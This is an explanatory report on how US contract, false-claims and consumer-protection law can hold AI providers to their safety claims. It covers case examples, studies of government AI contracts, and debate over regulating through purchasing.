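Even if an official drops a contract claim, others can sometimes still act against the provider. When federal money pays for an AI system, the Justice Department or one of the provider's employees can sue over a false safety claim, whether or not the buyer wants them to. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, and state attorneys general can also act on misleading claims, even when no government has bought the system.

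### From a false statement to a false claim

The False Claims Act applies to false requests for federal money, such as invoices, and not to lying in general. Whoever sues must prove that the request was false, that the company knew it, and that the falsehood was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay.

Suppose a federal department buys the benefits assistant on the same terms as the state agency and pays about $167,000 a month. Each invoice includes a statement that the integrator tested every release before launch. For nine months the statement is untrue.

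Falsity is easy to show here because the integrator stated a fact and its own records contradict it. A promise is much weaker evidence of falsity. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the City of Detroit, whose contract with the government included an agreement to comply with federal rules. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) explains that the court treated this agreement as a promise about the future, which could not support a claim of false certification. An integrator that promises at signing to test each release, and then does not, has broken its contract but may not have made a false statement. It does make a false statement when it sends an invoice stating that it has tested the releases.

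An invoice can also be false because of what it omits. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A mental health clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for counselling by staff who lacked the required qualifications. A teenage patient had died after a seizure. The clinic argued that it could be liable only if it had broken a rule that the government had expressly made a condition of payment. The Court disagreed, because a bill can mislead by describing a service while hiding a critical failing in it.

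The integrator also has to know that its statement is false. The U.S. Code defines knowledge to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no specific intent to defraud. A manager who signs nine certifications without ever asking the engineers could meet that test. Written warnings help to prove knowledge. Gibson Dunn describes a drug company that asked the Medicaid authorities to change a pricing rule, failed, and then allegedly went on reporting prices its own way. Another appeals court found this enough to let the case proceed. If the integrator logs a complaint as "read" when a script opens it, the department should write to say that this doesn't count, so that the integrator could hardly claim later to have misunderstood.

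Knowledge will be harder to prove when the claim concerns the model's behaviour. Fina and Suzor, in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement*, expect contractors to argue that bias or false outputs emerged from the model without their knowledge. Both work at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. This is another reason for buyers to ask for claims about process. An integrator may honestly not know how often the assistant invents an eligibility rule, but it knows whether it ran a test in January.

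The government can recover three times its damages plus a penalty for each false claim. Sidley's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025) lists the penalty as $14,308 to $28,619. Those amounts still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented officials from producing the inflation figure needed for the annual increase, according to Vought's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

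If a court found that the untested assistant was worth 20% less than the department paid for it, the damages over nine months would be $300,000. Tripling makes that $900,000, and penalties on nine invoices add between $129,000 and $258,000, for a total of $1.03 million to $1.16 million. The contract's liability cap would not ordinarily limit this total. A company that reports itself promptly and cooperates may pay only double damages.

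The state agency's purchase could also fall under the Act, which covers invoices to a body that spends federal money on a federal programme. In February 2026 two asphalt companies agreed to pay $30 million over road projects that the federal government funded and Ohio's transport department ran. According to Gibson Dunn's summary, the companies allegedly skipped required tests for more than a decade and submitted data copied from earlier results. An integrator that reused January's test report for a March release would be doing much the same. Most states also have false claims laws, though some cover only Medicaid.

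### When the buyer knew and paid anyway

*Escobar* made materiality the hardest element to prove. The Act defines a material statement as one that has a natural tendency to influence payment or is capable of influencing it. The Supreme Court called the standard "demanding." Making a rule an express condition of payment is relevant but does not settle the question, and showing that the agency could have refused to pay is not enough.

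In the Court's example, a supplier who knows that the government routinely cancels contracts for guns that don't shoot knows that shooting is material, even if the contract doesn't mention it. Conversely, the Court rejected as extraordinarily broad the government's argument that a health contractor who concealed its use of foreign staplers would be liable if the contract called for American ones.

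The government's conduct counts for more than wording in deciding whether a requirement is material. Evidence that the government consistently refuses to pay over a particular failing helps to show materiality. If the government pays a claim in full although it actually knows of the violation, that is "very strong evidence" that the requirement was not material.

This is a problem for buyers of AI, because everyone knows AI is imperfect. Fina and Suzor warn that a false claim about a model's performance may not be material if the government implicitly accepted some inaccuracy. Suppose the integrator claims that the assistant gives a wrong eligibility answer 4% of the time, but the department measures 7% and keeps paying in full for a year. The integrator would argue that the difference didn't matter to the department, and would probably win.

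The provider's argument would be much weaker if it had invented the 4% figure, because the department knew that the assistant made mistakes but would not have known that a test result was made up. The *Escobar* analysis depends on actual knowledge of the particular violation, so knowing in general that language models fail should not excuse a forged record. No court seems to have applied that distinction to AI yet.

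Under *Escobar*, a department that tests the assistant can end up with a weaker fraud case than one that never tests, because each full payment it makes after a bad result weakens the case. The department can protect itself by objecting in writing and withholding part of the payment until the integrator fixes the fault. A bill introduced in Minnesota in April 2026 would ease the problem under that state's false claims law by providing that payment despite knowledge of fraud does not decide materiality.

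### Writing materiality into the contract

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), the May letter that gave contracting officers a clause on political neutrality and truthfulness, contains the strongest wording so far. The contractor agrees that complying with the principles and the contract's disclosure duties is a material requirement and a condition of acceptance and payment.

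The disclosure duties concern safety more directly than the principles do. Contractors must document known risks and failure modes and, on request, describe the adversarial testing they did before launch. A contractor that described tests it never ran would misstate something both sides had agreed was material.

After *Escobar*, that agreement helps but is not enough on its own to win the case, and other parts of the same clause could help a defendant. If the contractor fails to comply, the department may give it time to correct the problem, and withholds payment only if the correction fails. A defendant could argue that a fault the department is willing to see fixed was never decisive. The clause also describes the AI's outputs as "advisory only", which supports the defence, expected by Fina and Suzor, that an official's judgement caused the harm. The letter does not apply to the large contracts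 under which companies run the department's laboratories.

The clause also carries a political risk. Gibson Dunn describes the Justice Department using the False Claims Act to pursue the administration's policy goals, including through a $17.1 million settlement with a technology company over its diversity practices. A contractor that certifies "ideological neutrality" risks triple damages over a standard that officials of another party might interpret differently. A buyer interested in safety should put safety and ideological neutrality in separate certifications.

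The benefits agency, or a federal department with the same assistant, could use wording like this:

> With each invoice, the provider certifies that during the period billed it tested every release under Schedule D before launch, and that the test results it gave the buyer are complete and accurate. If it cannot certify this, it will say why, and the buyer may withhold payment for the period until the provider has tested the release. The buyer accepts that the assistant will sometimes give harmful answers, up to the limit in this contract, but does not accept untested releases or inaccurate test records. The buyer relies on this certification in deciding to pay.

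The certification describes the past month, so it avoids the weakness in Detroit's promise. The sentence on harmful answers states what the buyer has knowingly accepted, which leaves a defendant less room to claim that the buyer accepted everything. An integrator that missed a test can still bill honestly, and if it signs the certification anyway, its knowledge is easier to prove. But the agency has to follow the clause too. If the integrator admits to an untested release four months in a row and the agency pays in full each time, the clause's last sentence will be of little use.

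The contract should also require the integrator to keep the test results, configuration and logs for each release. Fina and Suzor point out that by the time of a lawsuit the model may no longer exist in the form the government paid for. Whistleblowers generally have six years to sue, but GSA's clause requires preserving evidence of a security incident for only 90 days.

### Cybersecurity as the precedent

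Fraud cases over contractors' computer security claims are the best guide to how cases over AI safety claims might go. Like AI safety, computer security is hard for a buyer to inspect, and contractors often certify it themselves. The government recovered more than $52 million in cybersecurity fraud settlements in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, three times the previous year's total, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

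The money came from nine settlements. One of the largest, for $11.2 million, involved Health Net Federal Services, which administered health benefits for military families. The Justice Department alleged that the company had certified its compliance with security requirements while failing to scan for known weaknesses on time and ignoring its auditors' warnings. The defence contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in another settlement. It had reported a security score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale from -203 to 110. A consultant hired by the company later calculated a score of -142, but MORSECORP did not correct its reported score until almost a year later, after receiving a subpoena.

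These cases did not depend on a successful hack. When the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million in July 2025, the Justice Department maintained that Illumina's claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred, because the company had misrepresented the security of its products. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) likewise describes the department as focusing on contractors that knowingly misrepresent their compliance. By the same reasoning, the government could sue over false release tests without finding any family that the assistant had harmed.

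These settlements show what companies will pay to avoid a trial, not what a court would decide. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* notes that, with some exceptions, the government's claims remain allegations. Cybersecurity cases account for less than 1% of the year's total, while health care cases account for over $5.7 billion.

A published list of 110 security controls made the MORSECORP case simple. Defence contractors score themselves against it, so a consultant could recalculate the company's score. No such list exists for language models, so a contract's own test schedules have to take its place.

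There is no known False Claims Act settlement or judgment over an AI provider's safety claims. Gibson Dunn's list of settlements and judgments of $2 million or more from the first half of 2026 includes none. Whistleblowers file their complaints under seal, so a case may exist that the public cannot see.

### Suits by whistleblowers

Under the Act's *qui tam* provisions, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, typically 15% to 30%. In the example, an engineer who knew about the untested releases could receive between $155,000 and $350,000. Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, while the government opened 401 investigations itself. The whistleblower suits produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion.

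These suits matter to a buyer because they do not depend on its audit. The benefits agency's reviewer might check half of the integrator's process promises in a year, while the engineer sees every release. A provider considering a false claim has to take into account that anyone on its staff who knows the truth could sue.

The Justice Department investigates each complaint and can take the case over, leave it to the whistleblower or ask the court to dismiss it. In May 2026 it promised to review cases of fraud on federally funded, state-administered benefits within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 days at most. A false claim about an AI assistant for food aid might qualify. Gibson Dunn says one reason to let a whistleblower proceed alone is that the scheme is not novel or complex. The first AI safety case would be novel and complex, so the department would probably want to investigate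 further.

Whether Congress may give private people this power is in dispute. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that it could not, because whistleblowers act as officers of the United States without a valid appointment. The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, vacated that decision on 1 September 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026), the panel unanimously held that whistleblowers are not officers, but sent the case back for the judge to consider two further arguments, both based on the idea that only the president and people the president controls may enforce federal law.

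Holland & Knight (2026) expects suits to continue as before for now, since four other appeals courts already accept the qui tam provisions. The defendants had until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* identifies two appeals elsewhere that raise the same arguments, so the question may reach the Supreme Court through another case. If the challengers eventually won, the government could still sue, but it would lose the source of most of its cases.

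### Consumer protection cases

The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them, without showing that the government bought anything or that the company knew the statement was false. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it, so a provider that advertises "99% accurate" without having measured anything can face FTC action even if the figure turns out to be right.

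The Evolv Technologies case resembles the benefits agency's situation. Evolv sells scanners that use AI to look for weapons, many of them to schools. In November 2024 the FTC accused it of falsely claiming that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. The settlement barred unsupported claims and required Evolv to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, a right the contracts themselves may not have included.

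Later cases followed the same pattern. In December 2024 the FTC challenged IntelliVision's claim that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias. In April 2025 it accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests on general content showed 53% accuracy. Neither case led to a fine. Under its main statute, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can only fine a company for breaking a later order, at up to $53,088 per violation.

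The FTC can also withdraw its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the White House told it to review orders that burden AI innovation. Buyers therefore cannot count on the FTC to police their providers.

The commission is now investigating the largest model developers. In October 2026 Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic after a series of safety incidents. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the agency had begun investigating possible consumer protection violations in the summer. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the demands cover incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials. Investigators can use these records to compare what the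 companies told customers with what they knew. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It had announced no charges against either company by early December. The FTC's chairman also sits on a White House task force that seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it.

State attorneys general have similar powers, which Texas used against Pieces Technologies. The company sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. To support that figure with 95% confidence, it would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error, which would take a clinician 10,000 hours to check at two minutes each. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed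 that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain what they meant and how it had calculated them or have an independent auditor substantiate them, all of which the hospitals could have requested before signing their contracts.

The newer state cases are much larger. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, alleging deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other things. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the state also wants the court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging among other things that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States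 sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI points to the protections it has built into ChatGPT for children and has promised to keep improving them. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that the states want changes to OpenAI's safety practices as well as penalties.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. "Safe" may be sales talk, and "adequate" testing is almost as vague, so the states will do better where a specific record contradicts a specific statement. Their suits could still cost defendants far more than any contract claim. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over harm to children on social media.

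A buyer rarely receives any of this money. The penalties go to the state, and triple damages go to the federal government and the whistleblower. The benefits agency can still use such a case if its contract lets it end the agreement when a regulator acts against the provider over safety claims. A settlement or an order should be enough to trigger that right, without requiring a finding of wrongdoing, because companies usually settle without admitting anything.

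### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The $1 million maximum penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one false statement would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, which could easily be less than the cost of a year's safety testing.

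New York's RAISE Act will also let the state's attorney general sue large developers over false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law covers wrong advice on food aid, but both help the benefits agency if its integrator uses a frontier model. The model's developer can now be penalised for misdescribing its published framework, so the integrator can cite that framework in its own warranty with a little more confidence.

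### Whether liability makes providers say less

All of these laws punish statements, so a provider can reduce its risk by saying less. Providers already leave test results off the forms that buyers send them. A vendor that reports a 2% failure rate can be accused of understating it, but a regulator would find almost nothing to disprove in a claim of "industry-leading safety." The incentive to say less should be strongest under consumer protection law, where a provider can be liable for an unsupported figure that it sincerely believed. The False Claims Act's knowledge requirement and SB 53's good-faith exception both protect honest mistakes.

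One way to keep developers from avoiding penalties by staying silent is to require disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of catastrophic risk and prohibits materially false statements about it. The penalty is still needed, because a disclosure rule without one would encourage false summaries. But a developer can meet the requirement with a vague summary, and it can stay silent about every other kind of risk.

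A buyer can fill that gap by writing its call for bids so that bidders gain nothing by being vague. The benefits agency could require each bidder to state its failure rate on a specified test, with the number of trials, or to write "not tested". A blank answer would disqualify the bid. An answer of "not tested" would lose points but carry no legal risk if true.

*Escobar* also gives providers a reason to disclose known faults. If a contractor tells the government in writing that its assistant fails 7% of the time, and the government pays anyway, the contractor has strong evidence against a later fraud claim over that failure rate. It would not have this defence if it had concealed the rate. Lawyers who advise a company to say nothing about a known fault may therefore increase its risk, at least on federal contracts.

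## What signed AI contracts contain

The sample clauses would give the benefits agency strong rights, but few public buyers seem to sign contracts with such terms. Most of the evidence comes from US states and cities, because public records laws let researchers read their contracts. Private companies rarely publish theirs.

### Counting the provisions

For the Federation of American Scientists memo *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) divided 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida into 3,771 provisions and sorted them by subject. They classed 77% as boilerplate, such as clauses on indemnities or on events outside either party's control. Transparency provisions, which include audit rights and reporting duties, made up 5.3%. The memo does not account for all of the remaining provisions.

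The share of provisions in a category is hard to interpret, but it limits how many contracts can contain that protection. If about 90 provisions in the whole sample concern fairness and accountability, at most about 90 of the 215 contracts can have one. The table gives this limit for each category, allowing for rounding and assuming that each provision has one label.

| Subject | Share of provisions | Approximate number | Contracts that must have none |
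|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, including audit rights | 5.3% | 200 | at least 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 | at least 100 |
| Fairness and accountability | 2.4% | 90 | at least 123 |

So more than half of the contracts probably had no provision on bias testing, non-discrimination or accountability for the algorithm. It is much harder to tell from these figures how common audit rights were, because the 200 transparency provisions could be spread over almost every contract, or 40 contracts could have five each. Some of the provisions may only require a monthly usage report.

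The shares also don't measure a contract's quality. If the benefits agency added its warranty, access clause, audit clause and invoice certification to a contract with 60 other provisions, only 6% of the provisions would concern safety. The share would be 10% in a contract with 20 provisions, two of them vague promises to "cooperate with audits". Boilerplate can be valuable too, since an indemnity might cover the cost of the families' lawsuits.

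Some protections may also be missing from the count. The contracts average fewer than 18 provisions each, which is few for a government purchase, and states often put security requirements in separate documents that the contract only refers to. Kim and Kesari do not explain in the memo how they sorted the provisions or how often they made mistakes. *What Happens to Democracy When AI Makes the Decisions?*, Friedland's profile of Kesari's work, describes him separating out the relevant language and feeding it into software he wrote to find patterns. The project began with 40 contracts and now covers more than 2,500, so better figures may follow.

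Kesari's law students at Fordham University studied Wisconsin's contract for COMPAS, a system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They found that the vendor keeps the data Wisconsin supplies, and that the state can neither see the calculations nor reverse-engineer the scores. The vendor also disclaims much of the liability if someone sues the state for using the scores.

Giulia Cusenza, a legal researcher at the University of Bolzano, also analysed publicly available state contracts, looking at data access, ownership, acceptance testing, cybersecurity and the involvement of affected people. An abstract published by the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) reports "a persistent gap between policy aspirations and procurement practice" and calls purchasing a "blunt regulatory instrument". The abstract doesn't give the number of contracts or any percentages, and the article is still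 a working paper. Its conclusion supports Kim and Kesari's, but the two studies may cover some of the same contracts.

### Purchases that skip the negotiation

These counts leave out purchases that involve no negotiated contract, which may be the majority in some cities. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They checked 23 hours of recordings against the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. They recruited cities through personal contacts, so the sample leans towards large ones. They did not interview vendors, whose accounts might have differed.

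Employees described several ways to avoid inviting bids and negotiating a contract, including buying a cheap subscription with a government payment card, using a free tool or accepting a donation. A city could also "piggyback" on a contract that another government had negotiated, usually without reopening its terms. In one city, departments could spend up to a five-figure sum without the IT office knowing. Another city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5.

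Gifts can escape review completely. The data company Palantir donated its predictive policing software to New Orleans. Because the city did not treat gifts like ordinary purchases, important officials and council members did not know about the partnership, according to Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?*.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI tools through such routes. Nineteen interviews cannot establish a proportion, but they show why price is a poor guide to risk. A caseworker at the benefits agency who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and pastes in families' files would spend $240 a year, far below any review threshold, but the provider's standard terms would still bind the agency.

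Cities that did negotiate often got little. Vendors refused to say whether they would train their models on city data or how accuracy differed between demographic groups. One city found that its contract entitled it to only five support calls. Cities generally had to sign before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall. After harms appeared, three city employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

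The cities also got AI features in software they already had. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Others had office software their staff could not do without, and struggled to switch off its AI features.

### When the buyer can only adjust the output

Contract terms also affect which faults a buyer can repair. *Fairness Theatre* looks at software that predicts which students will not finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact them early. The researchers worked with an Ontario college whose staff can see little of how its purchased platform builds its models. They trained a similar model on the college's records, then imposed the limits of a typical contract on themselves: they could adjust the model's predictions, but could not retrain it or inspect how it worked. They did not analyse the college's contract or test the supplier's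 system.

Under those limits, they tried six published methods for reducing unfairness, using 42,138 student records kept out of the model's training. Before any fix, the model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students. Two methods widened the gap because the researchers' setup treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. One of them changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 95.6%.

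A prediction of success can harm a student, because advisers contact only the students the system flags as at risk. Among international students who did not finish, the share the model wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. Another method made the groups' rates almost equal, but only by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would then have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

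Some of these failures came from the researchers' own choices. When they reran one of the two methods, defining disadvantage by the model's predictions instead of group size, the gap between domestic and international students shrank from 16.1 to 8.6 percentage points, but the model then missed more struggling domestic students. The study also didn't test what the college could have achieved with full access to the model. No contract can remove some mathematical conflicts between fairness measures. For instance, when groups succeed at different rates, no method can equalise every common measure at once.

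Still, a buyer that can only adjust the output cannot correct the model's training data or its definition of success. The definition came from the college itself, which counts a student who transfers elsewhere as unsuccessful. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it tried to fix a biased assistant by editing its answers. Requiring the integrator to correct the fault, as the sample warranty does, is more useful because the integrator can change the instructions, the filters and the documents the assistant searches.

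### Why the terms are weak

The studies mostly agree on the causes. Cusenza names limited bargaining power, the vendors' better information and overreliance on generic templates. Bargaining power also depends on who in the buyer's organisation can block a purchase. Johnson and colleagues describe an official whose city required an AI review before any purchase. She rejected a product when its vendor told her that basic performance data was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

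Weak terms spread quickly when governments copy contracts. Under cooperative purchasing, one state runs the competition and negotiates a contract that other governments can join. Kim and Kesari found that more than four in five contracts in a national dataset came through ValuePoint, the joint purchasing programme of the National Association of State Procurement Officials (NASPO). The privacy group EPIC gathered the contracts through records requests and public databases for *Outsourced & Automated* (2023). Kesari told Friedland that the joining states "basically sign that same contract" with a few changes to fit their own laws. If the lead state leaves out an audit right, dozens of others may go without one.

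Small staffs make it attractive to copy existing contract language. According to Kesari, a single official may be responsible for buying an AI system and lack the time or expertise to tailor the contract. Johnson and colleagues found that even cities with a good list of questions struggled to evaluate vendors' answers. One privacy specialist asked how her department was supposed to know whether a vendor's reported accuracy figure was good.

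Long contracts keep drafting mistakes in force. The contracts in EPIC's dataset lasted seven years on average. A seven-year contract signed in December 2019 would be expiring now, and its drafters had no reason to include a rule on replacing a language model.

Michigan's unemployment agency is Kim and Kesari's main example. In 2013 it bought an automated system, MiDAS, that wrongly accused at least 34,000 people of fraud over two years. They put its false-positive rate at 93%. Neither the MiDAS contract, worth around $50 million, nor the $78 million, ten-year contract for its replacement had any meaningful provision for bias testing or independent performance audits. Such a clause would have helped only if someone had used it, but even a very small audit would have been enough to reveal the problem. If the 93% figure means that share of the accusations was wrong, a reviewer who rechecked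 20 of them would have expected to find about 19 mistakes.

None of these studies tests the causes against each other. City employees may blame vendors for omitting terms that their own lawyers never requested, and a buyer with strong bargaining power may still care more about price than about audits. The remedy depends on the cause, because a standard clause helps a buyer that did not know what to ask for but does little for one that asked and was refused.

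### Whether the proposed remedies work

The most common proposals are joint purchasing, standard clauses and a central team that reviews or tests systems. There is little evidence on how often buyers use them, and even less that they prevent harm.

Joint purchasing should strengthen the buyer's position, but a group gains better terms only if its lead negotiator asks for them. If 20 agencies each planned to spend $2 million a year on a benefits assistant, a provider that refused their audit clause would risk losing $40 million a year instead of $2 million. Cloud companies already accept pooled audits from banks, though banking law gives the banks extra support. States already buy AI together through NASPO, but those contracts still seem to contain few safety terms.

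In July 2026, the Open Contracting Partnership advised buyers to use NASPO and GSA contracts, pilots, and "sandbox" environments, where staff can try a tool safely. An existing contract saves a small agency months of work, but the agency should read the lead state's terms first and try to add its own testing and audit rights when it joins. Pilots can become cheap purchases that nobody reviews, so even a $5 trial needs a rule about which data staff may enter.

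Standard clauses make it easier for buyers to ask vendors for safety terms. The GovAI Coalition offers a vendor agreement that public bodies can attach to a contract. It requires the vendor to have a plan for AI incidents, fix those that occur, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. The coalition also aims to give its members collective bargaining power, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*. It now has more than 3,000 members from 900 government agencies, and its procurement committee does not admit vendors. In April 2026 San José's city council approved the coalition's move to become an independent nonprofit.

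The coalition's membership doesn't show how many contracts include its terms. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the items that mattered most to them. The interviews took place in the coalition's first months, so use may have grown since. The terms also apply only to purchases a city negotiates, not to those made by payment card or through another government's contract. Even a complete template leaves work for the buyer. The EU's model clauses have blank annexes to fill in, and vendors often return the coalition's FactSheet without performance figures.

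Australia's government also publishes model AI clauses, but there appears to be no public evaluation of whether agencies use them or vendors accept them. Kesari's collection of contracts could help answer these questions for American states. Researchers could compare contracts signed before and after an agency adopted a template, and check whether the audit rights remained after negotiation.

The evidence for central review is slightly better, because employees can describe decisions that it changed. Three of the seven cities set up AI reviews outside the normal purchasing process, which lets them cover free and cheap tools too. One city placed the review inside an online system that already handled its purchases, so staff were fairly confident they would catch any AI product. Rebecca's refusal is the clearest success, and it depended on her power to block the purchase.

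San José's Digital Privacy Office avoids delaying every purchase by approving low-risk requests quickly. For high-risk systems, it conducts an impact assessment and requires the vendor to complete a FactSheet, which cybersecurity and privacy staff review before testing and monitoring begin. The office has no dedicated budget line. Kim and Kesari call the approach proven, but they don't report how many systems the office has rejected or how many vendors changed a product because of its review.

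These teams mostly review documents and assess risks, and few seem to run their own tests. In one city, a vendor of gunshot detection software provided no performance evaluations or advice on how to do them, so the staff had to invent their own measures. Seven of the 19 employees thought monitoring and audits should be the vendor's job. Several interviewees wanted someone to vet products for them, which a shared testing team could do. But the vendors in the study tested their products on their own private data, so such a team would first need to build common tests for public services.

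## Purchasing as a substitute for legislation

Better templates and shared testing could help governments put safety terms into more contracts. Legal scholars call this approach "regulation by contract", and they disagree about how far it can replace legislation. Governments could also pass laws that apply to every provider, including those that don't sell to them.

### The case for contracts first

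A public body can change its contracts much faster than a legislature can pass a law. GSA's clause for language models took effect about seven months after its first draft, while Congress passed no general statute on frontier models. GSA needed no new powers, because any government that buys software can decide what to ask for.

Companies may also have fewer chances to weaken purchasing rules than legislation. Cat Casey, who advises law firms on AI, wrote in Bloomberg Government that California's order N-5-26 did not go through a committee stage where lobbyists could influence it. But the new certifications, which she expected to control access to state contracts from 28 July, are still not public. Companies did get to comment on GSA's clause, which then became less strict.

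The argument from leverage is stronger. A provider may lose nothing by ignoring a voluntary standard, but it loses the sale if it refuses a contract term. Casey points out that California is the fourth-largest economy in the world. Terms can also spread, because once the integrator has built an audit trail for one state, it can offer it to the next at little extra cost. Casey warns that states may adopt different versions of the terms, leaving providers with 50 standards.

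Contracts also let governments learn which terms work before they write them into law. If the benefits agency demands a failure rate below 1% and every bidder withdraws, it can try 2% in the next call for bids. A legislature that made the same mistake would have to amend the law. After a few years, lawmakers could adopt the limits that providers had met.

### Private terms as public rules

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, a March 2026 essay on surveillance, weapons and intelligence oversight, Tillipman called regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Two parties negotiate a contract in private, it binds nobody else, and they can change it without a vote.

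Her main example is OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, negotiated in a few days in February. After a public backlash, Sam Altman announced new wording on social media, under which the military would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Suppose an analyst has the model summarise 10,000 messages intercepted abroad, and the summary names 40 Americans. The Pentagon could say it never intended to watch them. A statute might contain the same ambiguity, but judges and congressional committees could settle it in public. Under the contract, the Pentagon interprets the wording first, and OpenAI can only object afterwards.

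A contractor achieves little by objecting after a use has happened. In an ordinary federal contract, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. Tillipman suspected that many of the military AI deals were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type outside the usual purchasing rules, under which a contractor has only the remedies it negotiated. Ending the contract would not undo the use. Technical controls, such as filters that OpenAI runs on its own servers, could stop a use before it happens, but she asks which term would prevail if a filter blocked something the contract allowed.

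Most of these problems arise when a provider tries to restrain its customer. The benefits agency is in a better position, because it can switch the assistant off or withhold payment. GSA's clause, which Tillipman has defended, also avoids some of her objections, because it is public and the same for all contractors. Her point about who is bound still applies, since the clause doesn't bind a developer that doesn't sell to the government. A later administration could also rescind the clause.

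### Why a purchasing office cannot police its own department

Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the British government for relying on purchasing to regulate its own use of AI. He argues that this approach depends on two presumptions, neither of which necessarily holds.

The first is that the public buyer stands above the contractor and can control it. With AI, the buyer would also have to control the department that uses the system. But a purchasing office normally works for that department, as Orla Lynskey explains in her Jotwell review of his article. Suppose the director of the benefits agency wants to cut spending and asks the integrator to make the assistant discourage people with incomplete files from applying. The integrator wants to please its customer and the purchasing officer reports to the director, so nobody who signed the contract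 has a reason to object.

Lynskey illustrates the harm with Robodebt, in which the Australian government wrongly demanded that welfare recipients repay benefits. The government's own method of estimating income caused the error, so a supplier's warranty would probably not have prevented it. She adds that purchasing law mainly applies before a contract is signed, while the department and the provider can keep shaping how the system works for years afterward.

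The second presumption is that the buyer makes the rules and the provider follows them. Sanchez-Graells replies that buyers rely on industry-written standards, and that the provider has more power than the buyer to set benchmarks and controls the self-assessments. The blank annexes of the EU model clauses are an example.

The second argument counts against legislation too. Lynskey notes that critics have made the same complaint about the EU's AI Act, which also depends on private standards. A regulator would have to compete for the same few experts. The argument mainly supports increasing public expertise, whichever kind of rule the government uses.

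The first argument is harder to answer, because no contract wording lets an official overrule the director she reports to. Outside reviewers who can block a purchase, or who report failed tests to the state auditor, solve only part of the problem. Sanchez-Graells wants an independent authority that would set mandatory requirements and approve public uses of AI before they begin. Such an authority would be a better safeguard, but it would probably need a statute, and departments will keep buying AI in the meantime. The authority could later require the terms that careful buyers already use.

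### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

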